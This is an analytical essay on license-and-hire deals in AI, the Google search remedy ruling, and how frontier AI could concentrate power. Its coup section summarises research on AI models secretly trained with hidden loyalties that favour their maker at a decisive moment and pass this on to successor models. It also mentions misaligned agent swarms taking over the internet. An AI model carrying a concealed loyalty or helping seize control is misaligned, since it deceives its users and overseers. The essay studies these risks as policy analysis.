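Inflection, founded in 2022, trained its own models and ran a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost its entire staff. The best account of how this worked is the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), which describes these steps:

1. Inflection and its shareholders accepted a payment for giving up any claim against Microsoft over the recruitment. Microsoft's job offers depended on this agreement.
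2. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and the vast majority accepted. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, became head of a new consumer AI division at Microsoft.
3. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's technology. Inflection still owned the technology and could license it to others.
4. Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could use it.
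5. Microsoft lent Inflection some of its former engineers for a time, because the new staff needed their help.

The CMA removed the prices from its published decision. *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026) cites a law review article that puts the license at $620 million and the waiver at $30 million. The total is about 16 percent of Inflection's $4 billion valuation. Investors reportedly got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times what they had put in. A buyer that acquires no shares has no obvious way to compensate the shareholders other than a license fee.

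Inflection appointed a new chief executive on the day of the announcement and turned to business customers. In August it said it would limit free use of Pi to save computing power.

Microsoft told the CMA that this was ordinary recruitment because each employee had decided individually whether to move, no offer depended on anyone else accepting, and Inflection kept its products. The CMA replied that the substance of a deal is what matters under British law, and that Microsoft had acquired a team with shared know-how and established projects, which it couldn't have assembled by hiring the same number of people on the open market. The CMA therefore treated the deal as a merger, and said that acquiring a team with the relevant know-how could be enough for a merger even without a license.

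It then cleared the deal on September 4, 2024. Pi had a very small share of British visits to chatbots and hadn't sustained its user growth. Competitors didn't see Pi's emotional intelligence as much of a threat and could copy it if customers wanted it.

Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection together had 60 to 70 percent of visits in the CMA's data, of which Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points. The CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's investment. If Inflection had 1 percent and the other two together had 64 percent, a full merger would have added 128 points to the HHI. But Pi's users stayed with Inflection, so the immediate effect was close to zero. Any real loss of competition would have come from losing what the team might have built on its own, and the CMA found little reason to expect much from that.

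### The other deals

Haekens describes three similar deals by Amazon and Google. The details come mostly from press reports, and some of the figures conflict.

| Deal | Date | Reported payment | Who moved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Nearly all staff | A supplier of AI to businesses |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | $25 million for the license; at least $330 million in all | Co-founders and two thirds of staff | Four employees by August 2025 |
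| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Two founders and 30 of 130 employees | A chatbot company that no longer develops its own models |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Founders and core technical team | 250 employees, in a company that another start-up bought |
| Nvidia and Groq | 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | The founder and at least one other executive | A chip company that still operates independently |

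*US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts the deal at $17 billion, while *Минюст США проверит сделку NVIDIA с Groq, но это ничего не изменит* (ServerNews, 2026) puts it at $20 billion. The executives who moved to Nvidia were Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder, and Sunny Madra, according to *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq* (Free Press Journal).

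Amazon's deal with Adept looks like a rescue. Adept's investors had put in $414 million, so even if they received the whole $330 million, they lost a fifth of their money. Character.AI's investors did much better, and Google hired only about a quarter of the staff. ProMarket ranks Google's deal with Character.AI as the most likely of the three 2024 deals to harm competition, followed by Microsoft's and then Amazon's. It recommends judging such deals by factors such as how closely the products compete, whether the license is exclusive, how much the buyer overpaid and whether a product disappeared.

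Google hired the founders of Windsurf, which made AI coding tools, and licensed its technology. Cognition, a start-up that also makes a coding assistant, bought the company and took on the remaining staff. If Google had bought all of Windsurf, Cognition would have gained nothing.

Groq's deal with Nvidia is the most worrying for concentration because Nvidia already dominated AI chips and Groq was one of the few companies designing an alternative. Groq still exists, but it has to compete without its founder against Nvidia, which can now use Groq's technology.

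### Did scrutiny produce these deals?

People involved in the 2024 deals told The New York Times that the companies wanted to sidestep regulators while getting ahead in AI, as Haekens recounts. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, by then chair of the FTC, also blamed the Biden administration's aggressive enforcement for such workarounds and said they "aren't necessary anymore", according to Consilium Law. However, Ferguson had opposed parts of that administration's approach, and Engine wants start-ups to be easier to sell, so neither is neutral.

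The timing fits their explanation poorly. Enforcement tightened around 2017, but the first of these deals came in 2024, when experienced AI researchers had become highly valuable. The largest came in 2025, after the Biden administration had left office. If its policies had been the main cause, the deals should have become rarer. Nvidia may still have wanted to avoid a review, since any administration would probably have examined its purchase of a competing chip designer. In that case, the cause would be merger control itself, and its recent tightening would matter much less.

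Speed is a common alternative explanation for these deals, but it overlaps with avoiding scrutiny, because the wait for approval is one of the main reasons an ordinary purchase takes so long. Companies agreed these deals within weeks, while the CMA cleared the Inflection deal five and a half months after Microsoft announced it. Even a company certain of approval could choose a license to avoid the wait.

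The value of the staff is an explanation that depends less on merger policy. Microsoft told the CMA that buying all of Inflection made no sense because it didn't want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another brand. The CMA found that internal documents supported this "to an extent" but also showed other motives, which it redacted. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023), a theoretical paper, considers companies that buy start-ups for their employees even when the start-ups aren't potential competitors. Such a company may hoard talent partly to keep it from rivals. This would give Microsoft or Google a reason to hire the staff under any merger policy, but it doesn't explain why they avoided buying the start-ups.

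The $620 million license also has an innocent explanation, since Microsoft said it needed one so that its new employees could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit. That justifies having a license, but it doesn't necessarily justify paying that much for it.

No published study appears to have compared the number of license-and-hire deals with the number of ordinary purchases before and after enforcement tightened. In the closest study, Cheng and colleagues classified 6,901 purchases of software companies from 2000 to 2022. They called a purchase "substitutive" if the start-up offered something the buyer already offered, and "complementary" if it filled a gap. After 2017, the share of substitutive purchases fell by 11.2 percentage points relative to trend, from a base of about 40 percent. The share fell by 16 points for young start-ups and 5.4 points for older ones. They conclude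 that enforcement changed what large companies bought.

Some of the paper's evidence points the other way. The fall was larger when the analysis left out the five giants that regulators were watching most closely, and it was no larger for deals big enough that companies had to notify the American authorities. Purchases of companies in the buyer's own product market rose, although regulators usually examine those hardest. The result also depends on the assumed trend. In the paper's simple correlations, substitutive purchases were slightly more common after 2017 than before, so the estimated fall is mostly a shortfall from a rising trend.

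The five giants started buying companies that overlapped less with their own services, which makes it plausible that they respond to scrutiny. But the data end before the Inflection deal and include only purchases, so they can't show whether the giants switched to hiring start-ups' staff instead.

### When avoidance becomes a backfire

Suppose large companies would buy ten AI start-ups if there were no merger control. With merger control, they buy two, hire the staff of five others, and leave three independent. Merger control has reduced concentration, though by less than its supporters hoped. If the companies instead hire the staff of all ten, it has achieved nothing. It backfires only if they buy or hire the staff of more than ten start-ups, or if the deals it encourages do more damage than purchases would have.

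More damage seems unlikely in most cases. A non-exclusive license leaves the start-up free to sell its technology to others, and the Windsurf deal left a product and 250 employees for a competitor to buy. The employees left behind often suffer, especially if they joined for a share of the proceeds, but that affects who gets the money more than market shares.

A stronger possibility is that companies made more deals. Once lawyers had worked out how to complete such a deal in weeks, a company might use the method for start-ups it would never have bothered to buy. Five well-known deals in two years are too few to show that this happened.

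Merger control could also backfire by discouraging investment in start-ups. Many investors expect to get their money back by selling to a large company, so they may finance fewer challengers if regulators block such sales. Cheng and colleagues cite research finding that Chinese antitrust rules for platforms reduced venture investment. This argument is weaker in AI because license-and-hire deals gave investors another exit. It would become stronger if authorities blocked those deals without making ordinary sales easier.

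The claim that merger scrutiny backfired is therefore unproven, even for Groq. If the authorities would have blocked a purchase, the deal left the chip market more concentrated than an effective merger law would have. But without any merger law, Nvidia could have bought the company.

### How authorities have responded

American law makes these deals harder to review than British law does. In early 2026, Ferguson asked at what point hiring a team becomes an acquisition of assets, which the companies would have to report to the government. In February, senators wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department to call for closer scrutiny. McKee and Alhorr (2026) report in *Acquihires and Labor Markets* that competition lawyers were still debating in May whether the law has a gap.

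Fridman (2026) argues that the agencies could close the gap without a new law by declaring that these deals count as purchases of assets. The agencies already review some licenses of intellectual property, and when they order a company to sell part of its business, they count intangible assets as part of what it must sell. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories* is more skeptical and compares the debate with an earlier one about companies that buy young rivals to shut them down. The supporting evidence in that earlier debate came from the pharmaceutical industry.

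A duty to notify would be useful even if most of the deals went through, as Inflection's did, because authorities would see the contracts before the staff moved. Afterward, they can hardly order engineers to return to their old employer.

The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia designed the Groq deal to avoid review, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia says the arrangement supports innovation. The investigation became public in September 2026. It could produce better evidence of motive than any study so far, because investigators can demand internal documents.

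In the European Union, a deal counts as a merger if it causes a lasting change of control over a business. Acquiring control of assets can be enough, but Haekens explains that the assets must amount to a business with its own market presence and turnover. This is harder to show for a research team that has never sold anything.

### The Google search ruling

In the Google search case, the court tried to predict whether a remedy would backfire before choosing one. Judge Amit Mehta had found in August 2024 that Google illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. Google paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it their exclusive default search engine. These payments totaled more than $26 billion in 2021, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

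The Justice Department and a group of states asked for a ban on nearly all such payments. Their economist predicted that a ban could move 31 percent of searches to competitors. In his September ruling (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), Mehta called that estimate too speculative but agreed that a ban might open the market. He still refused to impose one, mainly because it might harm Google's partners.

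In an invented example, searches from one browser earn Google $100 million a year, of which it pays the browser's maker $40 million and keeps $60 million. If the payments stop and the browser stays with Google because users prefer it, Google keeps all $100 million. If the browser switches to a rival but 60 percent of searches go back to Google, Google still earns $60 million. In that case, if the rival earns 70 cents for every dollar Google would have earned on the other searches and pays the browser's maker 40 percent of it, the maker's income falls from $40 million to about $11 million.

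Google could thus gain from a remedy meant to weaken it. Mehta expected that if partners kept Google as the default, it would save tens of billions of dollars on payments to Apple alone and could spend the money on improving its search engine.

The ban might also have increased concentration in other markets. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, testified that losing the payments could put Firefox out of business. Samsung and Motorola warned that they would have less to invest in phones that compete with Apple's. These companies had an interest in keeping the payments. Mehta admitted that nobody could predict the effects with certainty, but he thought the risk was "far from small".

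AI also made Mehta more willing to wait for competition than he had been at the time of the 2024 ruling, because investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that could replace some searches. The court banned exclusive contracts, including for Google's Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Google may still pay to be the default under non-exclusive agreements of up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. Mehta offered to reconsider a payment ban if these measures didn't restore competition.

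Critics reply that the payments preserve Google's dominance. Sharma (2025) argues in *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay* that Google can keep outbidding its rivals for both search and AI services. Mehta conceded that partners would have a reason to stay with Google because it can pay more.

Both sides have appealed. Google says it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, and wants the whole verdict overturned. The government wants the payment ban reconsidered. The appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the government filed the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on October 21, 2026.

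The government argues in its brief that Mehta should first have decided whether competition could recover without a ban. In its view, a court may choose the remedy that hurts third parties least only if several remedies would work. It warns that without this rule, the most successful monopolists could get the weakest remedies, because so many other companies depend on their money. It adds that the payments discourage Apple from building its own search engine, and that the ruling does nothing about this.

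This is a strong argument about the law, and about the long run, which Mehta's evidence hardly covered. It doesn't show that the predictions of harm to Firefox and a windfall for Google were wrong. A ban that exempted small browser makers such as Mozilla might avoid some of the harm, since they depend most on the payments, and it would still cover Apple, which receives most of the money. Google would still get its windfall if Apple kept it as the default, at least until a competitor became good enough for Apple to switch.

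## What the cases imply for concentration of power from advanced AI

Economists can estimate how a privacy law or a merger changes market shares. But many people who worry about concentration in AI are more afraid that a company or government with the most capable AI might become impossible for anyone else to restrain. Market shares don't measure this kind of concentration of power, in which a few people or organizations control decisions that others can no longer check.

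Power depends mainly on whether courts, legislatures, competitors and employees can still stop the people in charge. If a town has only one water company, the market's HHI is 10,000, the maximum, yet the council can limit the company's prices and a court can fine it. A firm with 2 percent of the world's AI sales could have far more power if an army depended on its software and nobody outside the firm could inspect it. Sales still matter to some extent, because they pay for compute and lobbyists, and because customers who can leave are some check on a firm.

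### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks could let a few people, or even one person, take over a country. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that established democracies would also be at risk.

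Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can delay an order, and workers can strike. If AI could do these jobs, refusing would do much less to stop a leader. A president could replace reluctant officers with systems built to obey the president alone.

*AI-enabled coups*, a summary from Forethought, the institute where Davidson works, points out that the loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might train a model to serve customers normally but favor its maker at a decisive moment. If that model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and an army might buy one without detecting the loyalty.

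A plotter might not need either kind of loyalty from machines that other people use. It could be enough for a few people to have exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's and to use it to plan against their opponents. Outside checks are weak in all these situations, because the company's own staff may be the only people who can see how it trained a model or what it uses the model for.

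The argument depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. Controlling a country takes physical force as well as good plans, and soldiers still fly most aircraft and guard most buildings. These are good reasons to doubt that a coup of this kind could happen soon, but safeguards such as audits for hidden loyalties take years to develop.

Competition is a more serious objection. If several laboratories have similar models, opponents of a coup can use one company's AI against another's. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Whether a lead of a few months would be enough for a coup depends on how fast AI is improving and whether AI's help with research keeps accelerating progress.

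In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson concludes from recent progress that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate, is moderately more likely than it had seemed. But a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow it down. If that happens, competitors will probably stay close to one another, and whoever owns the chips will have a great deal of influence over all of them.

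A plotter would also have to trust the AI, because someone who replaces an army with machines has few people left to call on if the machines stop obeying. That risk makes the plotter less likely to end up in charge, but everyone else would have lost control either way.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Sales figures cover only the models a company sells. In the example of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, suppose the leader moves half of the chips that serve its customers to its own research, and the customers it can no longer serve go to the other three firms in proportion to their size. The leader's share falls to 20 percent and the HHI falls from 3,000 to about 2,890. The market looks less concentrated, even though the leader is now improving its private models faster.

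The best public evidence about research inside a leading laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

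METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the causes add up, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier pace without that help. The estimate of the acceleration also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

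Faster progress widens the gap between what a laboratory uses and what it sells, even if the delay before release stays the same:

gap, in months of progress at the old pace = delay × speed

Measured in months of progress at the old pace, a three-month delay creates a three-month gap if the pace hasn't changed and a six-month gap if it has doubled. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, the gap is only about four months, and if it is three times the old one, the gap is nine months. The same formula applies to a laboratory's lead over its competitors, so a lead of "a few months" represents more progress than it did in 2025.

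Outsiders also learn about internal models late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public read this on November 5, sixteen weeks later. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it once made in 32.

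Anthropic's safety policy has another threshold, for progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's findings that the company had crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. Anthropic both wrote the threshold and judged when it applied.

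METR couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. The company said it didn't want to help other developers move faster. That motive is reasonable, but it makes the problem hard to solve, because the public often needs the same details to judge a laboratory's lead that competitors could use to close it. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion.

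In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to release a system. In November, a second OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that the company's agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at one kind of difficult coding.

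Researchers can check their employer's power by objecting, resigning or warning the public, but a company that needs fewer researchers can more easily ignore them. OpenAI still needs its researchers. Its use of AI in research is also expensive to copy. The median OpenAI researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, the $55,000 in donated credits that an average NAIRR project might have received would last 23 days.

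### Licensing developers

Licensing would make it illegal to train or use the most capable models without a government's permission. Amodei proposed something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), arguing that the government should be able to block both a model's release and its training or use inside a company if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

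The best defense of licensing is that regulators can watch five licensed companies much more closely than fifty unlicensed ones. A license can also cover a model that its developer never sells. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects many disputed decisions because the science of assessing these risks is immature, but still prefers that to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

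If developing advanced AI required a license, control would pass partly to the companies that held one. The economic cases are the most useful here because a license works like any other fixed cost or threshold. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, complains that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. The leader has paid that cost and some of its competitors haven't, which is the situation Salop and Scheffman described. Lawfare notes that Amodei has also argued for exempting smaller companies behind the frontier. An exemption would protect start-ups but do less for a company about to catch up.

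The rest of the control would pass to whoever grants the licenses, and the economic cases provide little evidence about that. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), in June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. A government can use this power to stop a reckless company, but a president planning a coup could also use it to punish a company that refused to help. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Fast appeals to an independent court would matter even more, because a company that wins its case two years later has already lost its place at the frontier.

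### A single national or international project

Some people would go further and merge the leading laboratories into one project, run by a government or by several. Hadshar and Davidson (2024) examined this idea in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

The case for merging Western laboratories is that they would stop racing one another, and so would have less reason to skip safety work. There would also be only one set of buildings to guard and one organization to inspect. Hadshar and Davidson weren't convinced that a merger would reduce racing or improve security, because a single Western project might alarm China into moving faster and would attract more determined spies. They thought a merger would clearly concentrate power, because nobody outside the project would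 have comparable AI. They recommended working on good governance whether or not the laboratories merge, rather than pushing for a merger.

Having fewer projects does reduce the number of people in a position to attempt a coup, and a simple model shows how this trades off against the loss of rivals. If there are n projects, each has a probability p of producing an attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability q, then

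chance of at least one successful coup = 1 − (1 − p × q)ⁿ

Suppose each project has a 5 percent chance of attempting a coup. A single project has no rivals to resist it, so suppose its attempt would have a 60 percent chance of success, which makes the overall chance of a successful coup 3 percent. With three projects, the overall chance falls to about 1.5 percent if rivals reduce an attempt's chance of success to 10 percent, but rises to about 3.7 percent if they reduce it only to 25 percent. The break-even point is about 20 percent, so under these invented numbers three projects are safer only if rivals reduce an attempt's chance of success to about a third or less of what it would be without them.

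The model treats attempts as independent and assumes that a merged project tempts a plotter no more than a company does. A project under the direct command of a head of state, with the army as a customer, is probably more tempting, which counts against a national project in particular.

An international project would do better on this point, because no single head of state could legally direct it. Governments could require approval from several members before anyone ran the strongest model. But the country hosting the data centers could seize them. To enforce the veto, other members would need their own copies of the model or their own data centers, which would give up part of the security meant to justify the merger.

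### Coordinated slowing by the leading laboratories

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The essay proposed three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators with access much like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states such as China. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. The second would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

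Parekh recounts that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to all of them and would presumably lose sales if they slowed down.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slowing down AI. Similar public statements don't usually prove an agreement on their own, but the subscribers' concern is real, because customers get less for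 their money when competitors agree to improve their products more slowly.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Specialists object less to the talks than to the exemption. When the US Chamber of Commerce questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

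The best defense of coordination is that no company can slow down for long on its own. If one company spends an extra six months on safety and the others don't, it loses its lead and a less careful company releases its model first. An agreement removes this penalty, and is easier to reach and verify among only a few companies. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that Anthropic is winning the race and that its proposals all happen to benefit it.

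Whether an agreement to slow AI development would protect the leader depends on its form. Suppose the leader has a capability score of 100, its closest rival has 94, and both gain 2 points a month, so the rival is three months behind. If everyone slows to 1 point a month, the gap stays at 6 points, but the rival now needs six months to cover it. If the slowdown applies only above a score of 100, the leader reaches 106 after six months. The rival reaches 100 after three months and 103 after six, so the gap shrinks to 3 points. A limit that applies only at the frontier is therefore much harder to describe as a cartel for the leader's benefit.

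At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. Lifland reports what the AI Futures Project's model predicts for each measure.

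| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay at Anthropic | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI takes over research | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period for every improved model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

The training delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect, but even double their estimate would be less than a week. Commercially, six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Anthropic is giving competitors time to catch up with its products, which a company wouldn't do if it only wanted to protect its position. However, it may not be giving up much of its research lead.

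The waiting periods do more because they limit the use of new models inside the laboratory. They also give outsiders time to learn what a model can do before it helps build the next one. Lifland thinks even 90 days is too short, and that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower AI development and an agreement with China.

Nobody can check compliance without access to the laboratories, so control would depend heavily on the evaluators. Karpf points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have legal authority. METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions and acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticized them. It did publish criticism, and it took no payment from the company except free use of its models. Even so, an evaluator is a weak check if the company can ask it to leave. If a law set the waiting period and guaranteed the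 evaluators' access, the companies wouldn't need a private agreement, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear.

### Restricted release of the strongest models

A laboratory can also withhold its strongest models from the public or offer them only to selected customers. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

The argument for restricting access to a model is that fewer criminals can then use it, and that a developer can't recall weights once it has released them. In September Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If that is even roughly right, giving everyone immediate access to the strongest models would be reckless.

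Restricted release gives control of a model to the laboratory and the customers it chooses. This creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about, which would barely show up in market data. When a company withholds a model from the public but its own researchers use it every day, it reduces the risks of public access while increasing the risk of concentrated power.

Keeping a model from criminals means excluding millions of anonymous users, but preventing a coup doesn't require giving those users access. It only requires that several independent institutions have access to AI about as good as the plotters', or at least know what the plotters have. A laboratory could refuse the general public while giving early access to competing companies' security teams, the legislature's own experts and the courts' technical advisers. Davidson and colleagues recommend this kind of sharing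 with multiple parties.

The choice of recipients would need rules too. If a laboratory could admit its friends and exclude its critics, as donors to America's computing pilot could when choosing which research to support, sharing models would protect nobody. A sensible rule would name the institutions in advance and limit how long a laboratory may use a model before sharing it with them.

### What carries over from the economic cases

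The cases are most useful for designing rules such as licensing laws. Like Virginia's tax exemption and California's SB 53, a licensing law would favor some companies over others depending on where legislators set the cutoff.

Companies also change their behavior to fit a rule, as some of the license-and-hire deals suggest. A limit on large training runs would shift work to smaller experiments, and a limit on releases would shift it inside the laboratory. Promises to slow down may weaken if nobody verifies them, as compliance with Europe's privacy law apparently did.

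The relevance of the cases on chips and data centers depends on whether compute limits AI research. If it does, measures that change who owns data centers also change who can build the most powerful AI. But if better algorithms can make up for a lack of compute, a laboratory with a modest share of it could pull ahead, and the three hyperscalers' 61 percent share of the cloud market would be a poor guide to who can build the most powerful AI.

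The cases cannot be used to estimate the probability of a coup. They concern gradual changes in markets where customers could switch and legislators could amend the law. The overall rise in concentration among web vendors lasted only months, whereas a group that had seized power would try to make its position permanent. An average effect of a few HHI points is also uninformative about a rare event, because an intervention could leave market shares unchanged and still give one official command of the country's only advanced AI.

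### The opposite error

Albert Hirschman, one of the two inventors of the HHI, also studied the claim that reforms backfire. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he called it the perversity thesis and showed that opponents of change had used it against the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. Hirschman accepted that some measures have perverse effects, but he objected that people assert such effects far more often than they demonstrate them.

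An AI laboratory that opposes an oversight rule can always argue that the rule will entrench the largest companies, even when it is one of them. That argument is incomplete without a comparison to what would happen if there were no rule. The rising cost of training would still tend to reduce the number of developers, and laboratories could still keep their strongest models internal. Karpf calls the present situation, in which a few technology companies race without restraint, "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". That may be too strong, but inaction needs the same scrutiny as any other policy.

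The risk of a backfire should count for more when a measure is hard to undo. It would be very hard for governments to split up a merged national project once it had the only advanced AI, so even a moderate risk of misuse is a strong reason not to create one. Waiting periods and thresholds are easier to undo. Legislators can set a waiting period to expire after two years unless they renew it, and they can lower a threshold that turns out to protect the wrong firms.

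Disclosure is one of the easiest measures to defend on these grounds. Large frontier developers already send California summaries of their internal risks. The legislature could require those summaries to report how far the developers' internal models are ahead of the ones on sale, and it could let independent evaluators see the evidence. The extra cost would fall on a few companies that already measure their own progress, not on start-ups without a frontier model.
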